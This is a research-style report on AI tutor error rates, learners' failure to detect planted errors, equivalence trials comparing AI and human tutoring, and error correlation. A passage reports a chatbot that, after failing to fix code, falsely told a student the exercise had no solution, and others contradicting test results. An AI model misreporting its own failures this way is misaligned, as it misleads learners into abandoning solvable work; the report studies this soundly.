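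Giving the tutor information about the task also improves accuracy. In the study that used GPT-5 as judge, researchers trained a small open model to tutor, and 43.1% of its replies were factually correct. The figure rose to 56.1% when they also told the model whether the pupil's solution was right. A tutor that works only from a bank of questions with checked answers can always have this information, but it isn't available when a pupil pastes in homework from elsewhere.

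Much of the gap between the two best-known error rates comes from the unit of measurement. Liu and colleagues found errors in 10.1% of conversations, about 70 times Eedi's rate of 0.14% of drafts. Their 900 conversations contained 10,461 messages. If half were the chatbots' and each faulty conversation had one faulty message, about 1.7% of the chatbots' messages were faulty, or 12 times the Eedi rate. Those messages were also long, with a median of 141 words, so there was roughly one faulty message every 8,000 words. If Eedi's drafts averaged 25 to 40 words, they had one error every 18,000 to 29,000 words, which reduces the gap to between two- and fourfold. The gap closes if the true number of faulty Eedi drafts was nearer 20 than five.

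Audit results also depend on who judges the tutor's answers and who employs the judge. Google and Eedi audited their own tutor, and Khan Academy measures Khanmigo's errors itself. Liu and colleagues list a public set of 188 real Khanmigo conversations from 2024. An independent auditor could apply the same rules to these, to newer Khanmigo conversations and to transcripts of human tutors.

Because the Eedi trial was supervised, pupils never saw the five known errors. In the Munich exam, the Playlab conversations and the Scratch lessons, errors went straight to the learner. A school that buys an unsupervised tutor based on a supervised trial should plan for the error rate of the tutor's drafts, including errors the trial may have missed.

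| Study | Model | Unit | Error rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | LearnLM (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Drafted message | 0.14%, a minimum | Teachers, who rechecked edited drafts only |
| *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Piece of feedback | 7.0% | Two of the researchers |
| Liu and colleagues, ordinary use | Mostly Claude models | Conversation | 10.1% | GPT-5.6-Sol, checked against two people |
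| Liu and colleagues, with extra instructions | Ten of the same chatbots | Conversation | 2.1% | GPT-5.6-Sol |
| *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* | GPT-5 | Reply | 3.8% | GPT-5 |
| *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* | GPT-4.1-nano | Reply | 61.9% | GPT-5 |
| Tio and colleagues | Four small tutoring models | 1,000 words | 0.27 to 0.62 wrong statements accepted | GPT-4.1 |
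| Kasneci and Kasneci | GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reply after the pupil pushes back | 14% gave way | Two models, with the researchers settling disputes |
| Al Hannan and colleagues | Four commercial chatbots | Reply to a pupil's mistake | 0% to 8.5% missed it | Small model trained for the task |
| Jacobs and colleagues, factual errors | Gemini 2.5 Flash, voice version | Spoken turn | 17.0% | Mainly one researcher, the pupils' teacher |
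| Jacobs and colleagues, missed mistakes | Gemini 2.5 Flash, voice version | Turn involving a mistake | 61.5% | Mainly one researcher, the pupils' teacher |

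## Experiments that give learners wrong answers

An audit can measure how often an AI tutor is wrong, but not how its errors affect learners. Comparing learners who happened to see an error with those who didn't would be misleading, because the first group probably asked harder questions. Some researchers therefore plant errors, then measure how many learners notice them and how much the errors hurt their performance.

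### A statistics chatbot programmed to be wrong

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics on a page resembling an online course platform. They programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic the learner was studying. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help at any time. They also had an online textbook and a search engine. They could report a problem with a button under each reply, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports. A control group saw no errors.

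Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a Stevens News article published by the university where Tiffany Li now works. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for the control group, so the errors lowered scores by about 35 percentage points. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

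The 15% counts only reports, so it may miss learners who noticed an error without pressing the button. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, 17 of 36 students admitted not reporting every mistake they spotted. That study paid no bonus for reports, so learners in this one probably reported more of the errors they noticed. It is also unlikely that most learners noticed the errors and kept quiet, because their scores would then have been nearly as high as the control group's.

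The practice scores combine two kinds of harm. Learners had the chatbot open while they worked, so some may have copied a wrong answer and soon forgotten it. Others may have come to believe something false about statistics, which is more serious.

A school trial in which the AI made its own errors has the same difficulty. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes giving high-school maths pupils OpenAI's GPT-4. Those who had it without safeguards later did worse on their own. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that this version gave the correct answer 51% of the time and that pupils copied its mistakes. But pupils who copy correct answers also learn little, so the trial can't show how much of the harm came from errors. Current models are far more accurate than GPT-4.

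### Why learners did not check

Many of Li's learners compared the chatbot's reply with what they already knew and looked no further if the two agreed. This works badly for beginners, who may know nothing that conflicts with a false statement. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, especially on a new topic, and its fluent, confident style encouraged this assumption. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

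Students report more checking than this when asked about their habits. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they identify false output. Of 96 useful comments, 46% mentioned verification. Most of these students compared the reply with lecture slides, books or other sources, while the rest questioned the same model again. The other comments described judging by feel, for example by whether an answer seemed illogical.

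Li's learners had a textbook and a search engine and still missed most errors. Students may check mainly when something already looks wrong. They can also describe only the errors they caught, and many of their examples were easy to detect. Nearly a quarter of their comments about kinds of error concerned wrong or invented sources, which a quick search reveals. Other comments described code that failed when the students ran it.

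A failed test doesn't always show a beginner that a chatbot is wrong. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student whose chatbot failed several times to fix faulty code, then claimed that the code had no fault and the exercise therefore had no solution. Other students received assurances from the chatbot that contradicted the results of the program testing their code. A beginner who believes the chatbot may give up on a solvable problem.

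Experts miss planted errors too, even when they check ratings one by one. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had made wrong. They disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. These figures can't be compared directly with Li's 15%, because judging a video is too different from learning statistics.

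### Wrong marks and later answers

A tutor can also do harm by misjudging what the learner has written. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, using an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois. Students explain in plain English what a piece of code does, and an automatic grader marks the explanation right or wrong. The grader was about 87% accurate, and the course's human teaching assistants were not more accurate by a statistically significant margin.

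The researchers analysed results from 36 students who did an online survey and 29 who did the same kind of exercise in an interview. To produce more errors, they set the system to mark two questions right and two wrong whatever the student wrote. After each question, every student saw model answers, which they could use to spot wrong marks. Later the students answered slightly altered versions of the questions. The table gives the chance of a correct answer on the altered version, adjusted for differences between students and questions.

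| First answer and its mark | Survey | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, marked wrong | 37% | 40% |
| Wrong answer, marked right | 16% | 29% |
| Correct answer, marked right | 67% | 67% |
| Correct answer, marked wrong | 36% | 62% |

Accepting wrong answers harmed students in both settings. In the survey, students recognised their mistake about 20% of the time when the system accepted their wrong answer, compared with 75% when it marked the answer wrong. When their answer was accepted, they also typically spent about seven seconds on the feedback instead of nine. After a wrongly accepted answer, students got the altered question wrong 91 times, and in 55 of those cases they repeated the original mistake or added new ones.

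Rejecting a correct answer clearly harmed students only in the survey, where the figure is based on just 19 cases. The harm was also different, because 22 of the 23 answers that went from correct to incorrect after a wrong rejection still showed that the student understood the code. These students had usually reworded a good explanation into a vaguer one. The researchers suspect that having to explain their thinking aloud protected the interviewees.

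Students were mainly on guard against having correct answers rejected. On average, they guessed that the grader rejected around a third of correct answers and accepted only about a tenth of wrong ones. Students have a reason to complain when a correct answer is marked wrong, but a reason to move on when a wrong answer is marked correct. Essay feedback carries a similar risk. In *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, students wrote about roller-coaster designs and used automated comments to find missing ideas before revising. A student who gets credit for an idea that isn't in the essay has no prompt to add it.

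An AI tutor that tells the pupil who forgot the gate that the answer is right therefore probably does more harm than one that wrongly questions x + y = 255. Counting each as one error hides this difference.

### Which learners are most at risk

In the chatbot experiment, people with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Practice scores dropped more for women and for learners who knew less statistics beforehand. Stevens News does not explain the difference between women and men. All these differences are less certain than the overall result because the 177 participants were divided into several groups.

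Wrong feedback also harmed strong students in the programming course. When the system accepted a wrong answer in the survey, the chance of a correct later answer fell from 45% to 19% for students expecting an A and from 24% to 11% for those expecting lower grades, a drop of a little over half in both groups. The students expecting an A also recognised fewer of the wrongly accepted answers, about 18% compared with 28% for the others, perhaps because they were more confident in what they had written.

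The two results are compatible. Weak prior knowledge matters most when a beginner asks a chatbot for an explanation, because the beginner has little to check it against. A student who submits an answer has already formed a view, and a tick confirms that view however able the student is.

In her doctoral dissertation, *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, Li (2025) suggests keeping such chatbots away from students who are meeting a concept for the first time and using them later, for instance in revision. She also calls for an assessment of the likely impact before anyone deploys such tools. The advice to wait is hard to apply in a tutoring programme for pupils who have fallen behind, because they are likely to know less and to have fewer people to ask. If errors harm these pupils more, an error rate averaged over all pupils understates the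 harm to them.

### Children and planted errors

All of Li's participants were adults. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, showed planted errors to 115 children and teenagers, mostly in primary school, who were building their own chatbots. When a child's instructions were vague or inconsistent, the system could rewrite the chatbot's reply to be fluent but false. Nothing on the screen showed this, and the children couldn't turn it off. The number of false replies each child saw depended on how well they had written their instructions.

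The researchers measured what children thought made a chatbot trustworthy. They did not report how many errors the children caught or how the errors affected their learning, but some of the findings bear on how children might treat a tutor. The children could set how confident their chatbot sounded on a scale from 1 to 3. The primary and middle-school groups chose averages of 2.68 and 2.62, and the high-school group 2.29. Surveys of the older children showed that the workshop had made them more aware that chatbots invent things, but many still built chatbots that sounded confident.

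Ten of the 34 hobby chatbots that middle-school pupils built were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil who had built two chatbots, one of them meant to be wrong, considered both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do". An adult would call the second chatbot's behaviour reliable but would not believe its answers. The age groups attended different workshops, with different activities and schedules, so the gap in confidence settings may not be due to age. But if younger pupils do take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, they would probably report even fewer errors than Li's adults did. Nobody has yet run Li's experiment on the age groups that school tutors serve.

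### Shorter replies and constant warnings

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) then changed the chatbot instead of the learner in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, testing one chatbot that wrote less and another that always expressed uncertainty.

Learners with the less wordy chatbot were better at detecting errors in reasoning. A reader can catch a step that doesn't follow by reading closely, which is easier with a short reply. A false fact is harder to catch this way because it may fit with the surrounding text. The shorter replies did not lead learners to use other resources more.

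Learners whose chatbot expressed uncertainty adopted fewer of its incorrect replies, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Some seem to have relied on the chatbot less without doing other work instead, and the researchers conclude that designers need to keep such learners engaged. The researchers also want warnings to be more credible, which is hard when the chatbot attaches one to every reply.

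Suppose 5% of a tutor's replies contain an error. If every reply carries a warning, the warnings don't help a learner decide which replies to check. Now suppose the tutor warns about 80% of its wrong replies and 10% of its correct ones. Out of 1,000 replies, it flags 40 wrong ones and 95 correct ones, so a flagged reply is wrong about 30% of the time. Only 10 of the 865 unflagged replies, or 1.2%, are wrong. A learner with little time could check the flagged replies first. This works only if the tutor can detect its likely errors, and Li's experiment did not test selective warnings.

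### What one error costs

The 35-point loss is probably near the upper end of the harm a single error does, because Li's team planted each error in the concept the learner was practising, where it directly affected the answers. Many real errors are less central, like the stray Chinese characters in one of the Eedi drafts. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* suggests that students who confidently notice an error may even learn from the extra time they spend on the question.

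A rough estimate of the effect in ordinary use has to combine the loss from each error with an error rate. Suppose a tutor is wrong in 1% of its replies and a pupil relies on one reply for each problem. If each error lowered the score as much as Li's did, the pupil's average score would fall by about a third of a point. If the pupil needed ten replies per problem and any one error did the same damage, 9.6% of problems would be affected and the score would fall by about 3.4 points. A school would then need to know whether the rest of the tutoring raises the score by more than that.

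The 15% may be too high for ordinary use, even though the loss is probably exaggerated. Li's learners had a report button under every reply and were paid for using it. A pupil at home has no such button or payment, and has little reason to suspect a reply that follows 200 correct ones. The study was also quasi-experimental, so it lacked some of the controls of a fully randomised experiment, and the researchers used statistical modelling to separate the effect of the errors from other differences.

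None of the chatbot or autograder results shows how long the harm lasts. In the programming course, for example, students answered the altered questions in the same sitting as the originals. Earlier laboratory work gives some reason for concern. Li, Hsu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people failed to learn a task from inaccurate feedback and did not start learning immediately once the feedback became accurate. But the tasks in this research are simple, such as matching symbols, and the feedback is wrong far more often than a decent tutor's would be. It is therefore unclear whether a pupil who picks up one false idea about standard deviations would lose it at the next lesson or still hold it at the exam.

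### The missing comparison with teachers and textbooks

A comparison with human teachers requires testing them in the same way, but the evidence is thin. *An Examination of the Effects of Feedback Accuracy on Academic Task Acquisition*, a 2013 thesis, found little research on the subject. Li, Hsu and colleagues cite a study by Brand and others in which inaccurate feedback made people more likely to fail to learn a simple matching task, whether it came from a person or a computer. This is a reason to expect a teacher's wrong tick to do about as much harm as an AI tutor's. In the programming course, the teaching assistants were about as accurate as the autograder, so replacing them with the autograder would probably have left students with about as many wrong marks. It is not known whether students would have questioned a teaching assistant's tick more often than the autograder's.

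Learners might catch more errors from some sources than from others. In a class of thirty, any pupil can object to what the teacher writes on the board, while a pupil alone with a chatbot has no classmates to spot its mistakes. But pupils may be more willing to doubt a chatbot than a printed textbook, and challenging a chatbot is less embarrassing than challenging a teacher.

Researchers could test this by adapting Li's design. They would teach the same statistics lesson from a textbook page, a filmed teacher and a chatbot, put the same false statement into each, and give every learner the same way to report it. A second test a month later would measure lasting harm. If each learner met one error, about 120 learners per source would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between reporting rates of 15% and 30%.

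## Trials that compare AI tutoring with human tutoring

A school can choose between an AI tutor and a human one without knowing how much harm each error does. It needs a trial in which researchers randomly assign learners to one or the other, then give everyone the same test without help. Learning a false rule will lower a learner's score and understanding fractions will raise it, so the score reflects the errors and the benefits together.

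In a trial of this kind, unlike an audit, nobody has to decide whether imprecise language counts as an error, choose between messages and conversations as the unit, or spot every false statement. Errors also count in proportion to the harm they do. Suppose one tutor's teaching adds 12 points to a pupil's test score and its errors take away 1, while a more cautious tutor adds 8 points and makes no errors. An audit would favour the cautious tutor, although its pupils end up three points behind. However, a trial's results apply only to the learners, subject and length of time it covers, and a poor result doesn't show the developer what to fix.

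### How an equivalence test works

Most trials are designed to detect a difference between two groups. Failing to find one doesn't show that the groups are the same, because a small trial can easily miss a large difference. If a trial with 30 pupils put the AI tutor 5 points behind the human tutor, with a plausible range from 17 points behind to 7 ahead, the difference would not be statistically significant. A school would still be unwise to treat the two tutors as equally good.

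In an equivalence test, the researchers have to show that any difference is smaller than the equivalence margin, the largest difference they agree in advance to treat as unimportant. *StudentBench*, published in September 2026, applies the test to AI and human tutoring for the GRE. The calculation has five steps:

1. Work out each student's learning gain, which is the percentage of questions they got right after tutoring minus the percentage before it.
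2. Set the margin. The researchers used a quarter of a standard deviation of the learning gains. The standard deviation was about 16.4 points, so the margin was 4.09 points in either direction, or slightly more than one question on a 27-question test.
3. Estimate the difference between the groups, adjusting for students' starting scores. Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than those with human tutors.
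4. Calculate a 90% interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. It ran from −2.18 to 1.03.
5. Check whether the whole interval lies between −4.09 and 4.09. It does, so the two kinds of tutoring count as equivalent.

The procedure uses a 90% interval instead of the usual 95% because it combines two tests. One checks whether the AI tutors could be worse by the full margin, and the other checks whether they could be better by that much. Each test allows a 5% risk of error, which leaves 5% outside each end of the interval.

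The result depends heavily on the margin. The researchers chose a size that earlier analyses had used for reading on screens and for psychotherapy, which has little to do with how large a drop in score would matter to a GRE candidate. Human tutoring added about 7 points to what students gained without tutoring, so with a margin of 4.09 points, an AI tutor could pass with less than half the benefit of a human one if the trial were large enough to measure its effect precisely. The pooled AI result was much better than that. Even at the bottom of the interval, AI tutoring would keep about 70% of the human benefit, and it also passed with a tighter margin of a fifth of a standard deviation.

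### One hour of GRE tutoring

The researchers recruited students through Handshake, a careers platform, and paid each $50 regardless of their score. The analysis covers 2,383 adults with a median age of 21. Each took a test in GRE Quantitative (maths) or Verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They then had an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or, in the control group, videos unrelated to the GRE. Finally, they took a second test whose questions matched the first in topic and difficulty.

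The researchers tested 13 AI tutors in each section, ranging from small open models to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The AI tutors worked without human supervision, using short instructions and the student's answers to the first test. The human tutors taught by video call. They had either written questions for the testing companies ETS or Kaplan or spent at least five years tutoring for the GRE.

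Students gained an average of 14.9 points with human tutors and between 12.1 and 16.0 with the 12 AI tutors that the researchers tested in both sections. The control group gained 7.8 points from reviewing their mistakes and taking a second test, so about half of the gain with a human tutor would probably have come without tutoring.

| GRE section | Human-tutored sessions | AI minus human, in points | 90% interval | Margin | Equivalent? |
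|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 61 | 0.88 | −1.80 to 3.56 | ±4.14 | Yes |
| Verbal | 79 | −2.19 | −4.31 to −0.07 | ±3.89 | No |
| Both | 140 | −0.58 | −2.18 to 1.03 | ±4.09 | Yes |

AI tutoring failed the test in Verbal because the bottom of the interval falls outside the margin. The whole interval is also below zero, so the human tutors were probably better there, by between almost nothing and just over one question in 27. When the researchers compared the gaps in the two sections directly, the difference could easily have been chance, so the results don't show that AI tutors are better suited to maths than to verbal reasoning.

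The comparison is weakest on the human side. There were 2,139 AI sessions but only 140 human ones, with nine tutors in each section. Some tutors taught many students and some students took both sections, so the results are linked, and 102 of the 140 sessions belong to a single linked group. After allowing for this, the researchers had about as much independent information as they would get from two or three separate groups. When they left out the 86 students who took both sections, the interval was −1.62 to 1.52, still well within the margin. Leaving out any one human tutor didn't change the conclusion either.

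A simpler analysis that ignored starting scores did not establish equivalence in either section. Adjusting for starting scores is fairer, because the students with human tutors happened to start about five points lower than those with AI tutors, but the finding of equivalence depends on that adjustment.

Nine experts also can't represent human tutors in general. They are a demanding standard, though, and an AI tutor that matches them would probably do better than many of the tutors a school could hire.

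The researchers also tested the 12 AI tutors individually, and six passed. The cheapest was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which cost about 7 cents per session compared with a reference price of $75 for a human tutor. Its interval ran from −3.93 to 1.75, just inside the margin, and it would have failed with the tighter margin. The researchers did not adjust for running 12 tests, which makes it more likely that a tutor passed by chance.

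### Disputed answers and learning

*StudentBench* also allows a rare comparison between a tutor's accuracy and what its students learned. Students disputed 2.4% of marked answers in maths and 0.5% in Verbal, or about one dispute for every two maths sessions and one for every eight Verbal sessions. The rate varied a lot between tutors. Students taught by GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, disputed about 11% of maths answers. The rates seem to reflect accuracy, because tutors whose maths examples experts judged more accurate tended to receive fewer disputes.

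Despite these disputes, students with GPT-5.4 mini gained 13.0 points, close to the middle of the AI tutors and well above the control group. GPT-5.4 mini narrowly failed the individual equivalence test but passed when the researchers excluded students who took both sections. They detected no difference in learning gains among the 12 AI tutors.

The errors may have done little harm because these learners could spot many of them. They were adults who got almost half the questions right before tutoring, and they could press a button to reject a marked answer and move on. Or the trial may have been too small to detect the harm. Each tutor taught about 160 students, so its average gain is uncertain by more than two points either way. Under either explanation, a school would still have reason to worry about pupils meeting a topic for the first time, since beginners in Li's statistics experiment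 missed most of the errors.

Handshake AI employs the researchers and funded the study, and as an AI company it has an interest in a result that favours AI tutors. The researchers have published their data and code, so others can rerun the analysis with a different margin.

### Pupils whose teachers checked the AI's messages

The Google and Eedi trial is the main comparison with human tutors that involved school pupils. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports results for 165 pupils, of whom 91 received written hints after a mistake and 74 received tutoring by text chat. Each time one of the 74 needed help, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM with a teacher checking every message. Pupils couldn't tell from the screen which they had.

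| What pupils did after the help | Written hint | Human tutor | AI with a teacher checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most, because the pupil had just moved to a new topic and had no help with the question. The AI sessions were 5.5 points ahead of the human ones, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 ahead. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that the AI sessions were better. The bottom of the range is more useful to a school that only wants to avoid a worse result. If the school could accept a loss of up to two points, this trial would meet its standard.

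The result applies to teachers working with AI, not to AI alone. Before pupils saw the drafts, teachers corrected the known errors and cut short much of the tedious questioning. A pupil working alone with the model might have stopped replying, so the model could have done worse without supervision even if its drafts had contained no errors.

The choice of human or AI tutor also changed from session to session, so the same pupil often had both. This helped the researchers separate the tutor's effect from differences between pupils, but they couldn't measure the effect of months with one kind of tutor. Tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from the AI's drafts. If they used these in their own sessions, the trial understates the difference between human and AI tutoring.

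Neither trial compares an unsupervised AI tutor with human tutors for school pupils. More recent evidence is less favourable to AI. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports a study in which one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. The researchers also warned that evidence for AI tutors is "lacking", even as the government plans to provide them for disadvantaged pupils.

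### Weaker results in schools and universities

The Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues, from autumn 2023, is now mainly of historical interest because its chatbot ran on GPT-4. According to The Hechinger Report, the trial involved nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11, and those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% lower on the test that followed. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice results by 127%, but those pupils scored about the same on the test as pupils who had practised alone.

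The ordinary chatbot used a wrong method 42% of the time and made arithmetic mistakes 8% of the time. The researchers had given the hint version the correct solutions, which greatly reduced its errors. But the hint version also withheld answers that pupils could copy, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of errors either. Pupils' practice scores alone would have made both chatbots look very successful.

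A long trial of a more recent tutor also found small gains. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that access to Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The effect was close to zero in the first year and 0.084 in the second, when pupils practised more. The estimate is 0.14 for pupils who took part for the whole second year. Human tutoring programmes raise scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 62nd.

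The comparison with human tutoring is indirect because no pupils in the Tennessee trial had their own human tutor. The 0.3 figure for human tutoring comes from other programmes with different pupils. Some of those programmes were expensive and held daily sessions, while Khanmigo cost about $15 per pupil per year.

The tutor's errors are unlikely to explain the small gains, because pupils rarely messaged it. The median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains also matched those that other researchers estimated for Khan Academy practice without AI. The trial is a poor test of how accurate a tutor should be, because pupils used this one too little for it to help or harm them much.

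The same kind of help may do more where what pupils would otherwise get is weaker. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial of Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor, in eleven schools in Ghana. Two sessions a week raised pupils' growth scores by about 0.36 standard deviations, several times the gain in Tennessee. The tutors, schools and tests all differed, so the weaker alternative is only one possible reason for the difference in gains.

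An AI tutor can also leave students worse off. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Barshay (2026) writes in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the University of Maryland had developed the assistant and wanted evidence before giving it to all 40,000 of its students. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added it to their courses in autumn 2025. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Activity on the university's online course system fell by 0.90 standard deviations, a very large drop.

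Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes the researchers' suggestion that the assistant displaced students' existing learning activities. An error audit would miss this harm, because a student who skips the reading after an accurate chat still loses what the reading would have taught. But the estimate comes from a small number of instructors, so differences in how they taught or graded could account for part of it.

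Barshay also reports a more encouraging result from the same researcher. In Arizona, pupils aged about 11 to 14 who solved at least two problems a week with an AI maths tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But teachers and pupils decided how much to use it, so the more motivated pupils may have done better anyway.

### A tutor that steps in after each mistake

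If pupils rarely ask for help, developers can have the tutor start the conversation. Asher and colleagues tested this with 400 American adults who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem. Participants worked through three harder problems, including one about a dog daycare's gated yard. After each attempt, they received the correct answer alone, the answer with a standard explanation, an explanation that also covered their own mistake, or a chat with an AI tutor that asked guiding questions. No one checked the tutor's messages.

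The tutor led learners to a correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). On new questions that used the practised skills, its learners scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than those who read explanations. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). On questions that went beyond the practised skills, the tutor's learners did no better than the others.

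They also spent 13.3 minutes on the practice, compared with about 7 minutes for the other groups. The experiment did not test whether another six minutes of ordinary practice would have helped just as much. It also didn't include human tutors, so it can support the claim that guided questions beat written explanations, but not that they match human tutors.

Explanations of a learner's own mistake did not reliably help more than standard ones. Errors in such explanations may therefore matter less than errors in the questions and right-or-wrong judgments that guide the learner's next attempt, but the experiment did not test this by deliberately introducing errors.

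In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built AI help into maths practice that required pupils to get three questions right in a row. The gains on a test a week later were only marginally significant and mostly involved the material pupils had practised.

### What the trials leave open

These trials provide little evidence about young children. The GRE and fencing studies involved adults, the Eedi pupils were 13 to 15, and the Tennessee pupils were in grades 6 to 8. Oreopoulos and Low mention a study of a reading program in American elementary schools, which pupils used for only minutes a week. When human tutors encouraged them, they used it more, but their results did not improve. A seven-year-old who can barely read the tutor's replies is less likely than an older pupil to notice when one is wrong.

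Long and regular use is just as uncertain, because pupils so often stop using the tutor. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions on an AI tutoring program, but averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and five in another. The GRE students had to spend the full hour with their tutor to be paid. That hour is a reasonable test of the teaching but a poor guide to a school year, when a pupil might meet the same false rule many times or lose interest early on.

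Realistic trials can't detect rare but serious errors. Suppose one learner in 200 picks up a false rule from an AI tutor that lowers their test score by 20 points. The average falls by only 0.1 points, while the interval in *StudentBench* is more than 3 points wide. If gains varied as much as those of the GRE students, researchers would need roughly 400,000 learners in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the loss. They could find such errors far more easily by reading conversations, so audits are still needed even when a trial result is good.

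Equal averages can also hide unequal results. Suppose every student with a human tutor gains 15 points, while 90% of students with an AI tutor gain 17 points and the other 10% pick up a misconception and lose 3. Both groups average 15 points, so the AI tutor would easily pass an equivalence test, even though one in ten of its students knows less than before. The human-tutored group could instead be the one with students who lose points, since a human tutor who explains a topic badly may mislead every student they teach.

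The GRE data would allow a first check for misconceptions that average scores conceal. Each question on the first test has a partner on the second with the same topic, format and difficulty. For each tutor, researchers could count how often students got a question right before tutoring and its partner wrong afterwards. Some of these reversals will be careless slips, and the control group provides a rate for those. If reversals were more common with AI tutors than with human ones, and clustered in the same topics, that would suggest misconceptions. Researchers would need a third test several months later to see whether the misconceptions lasted.

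## Shared errors and how they are corrected

One AI tutor might teach a few pupils wrongly on every topic, while another with the same error rate teaches every pupil wrongly on a few topics. These tutors differ in error correlation, the degree to which the same error reaches many learners, or the same learner many times. Error correlation doesn't change how many pupils learn something false on average, but it affects how likely anyone is to notice the error and how much a single correction achieves.

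### The same average with a different spread

Suppose 1,000 pupils are learning what a standard deviation measures, and each has a 5% chance of learning it wrongly. On average, 50 will get it wrong, whoever teaches them. How far the actual number is likely to be from 50 depends on how the teaching is arranged.

| Who teaches the 1,000 pupils | Standard deviation of the share misled | What usually happens |
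|---|---|---|
| A different tutor for each pupil, with independent errors | 0.7 points | Between 36 and 64 pupils learn it wrongly |
| 40 teachers with 25 pupils each | 3.4 points | Anything from none (one time in eight) to 100 or more (one time in seven) |
| One AI tutor that teaches everyone alike | 21.8 points | Nobody learns it wrongly 19 times in 20, and all 1,000 do the other time |

These figures come from one formula. Let p be each pupil's chance of learning the concept wrongly and m the number of pupils. Let r be the correlation between two pupils' errors, from 0 (one pupil's error is no guide to another's) to 1 (both are right or both are wrong). The variance of the share misled, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

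p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)r] / m

Each pupil contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total number misled, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of pupils adds r × p(1 − p). Dividing by m² gives the variance of the share misled. With r = 0, this variance is 0.0475/1,000 and the standard deviation is 0.7%. With r = 1, they are 0.0475 and 21.8%. With the 40 teachers, each pupil has 24 classmates among the 999 others, so r averages 24/999, or 0.024. The term in square brackets is then 25, and the share misled varies as much as it would among 40 independent pupils.

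A small correlation matters a great deal when there are many pupils. When r is only 0.01, the standard deviation is 2.3 points, over three times the figure for independent errors. Adding more pupils cannot bring it below the square root of p(1 − p)r. Teaching more topics does reduce the variation over a whole course. If an AI tutor's errors on 100 topics are unrelated, the standard deviation over the course is 2.2 points, although on each topic the tutor still makes an error with all pupils or none.

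Correlated errors also make it harder for pupils to correct one another. If a pupil who has learned the concept wrongly compares notes with a friend whose errors are independent, the friend has only a 5% chance of being wrong too, so the two will usually disagree and may look it up. If both used the same tutor and r is 1, they will always agree, and comparing notes won't reveal the error.

### Slips and systematic errors

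Real AI tutors fall somewhere between the first and last rows of the table, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Some of its errors are random slips that vary from reply to reply, so they reach pupils almost independently and r is close to 0. Others are systematic errors that recur whenever a pupil asks a similar question, so they reach nearly everyone who asks and r is close to 1.

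One way to tell random slips from errors a model repeats is to ask it the same question many times. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) had a December 2022 version of ChatGPT write worked solutions to 75 algebra and statistics problems, and 32% were wrong. They then generated ten solutions to each problem and kept the most common answer. The error rate fell to between 0% and 2% in the three algebra subjects, so most errors there must have been slips. In statistics it fell only to 13%, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. Current models are far more accurate, but the method still works.

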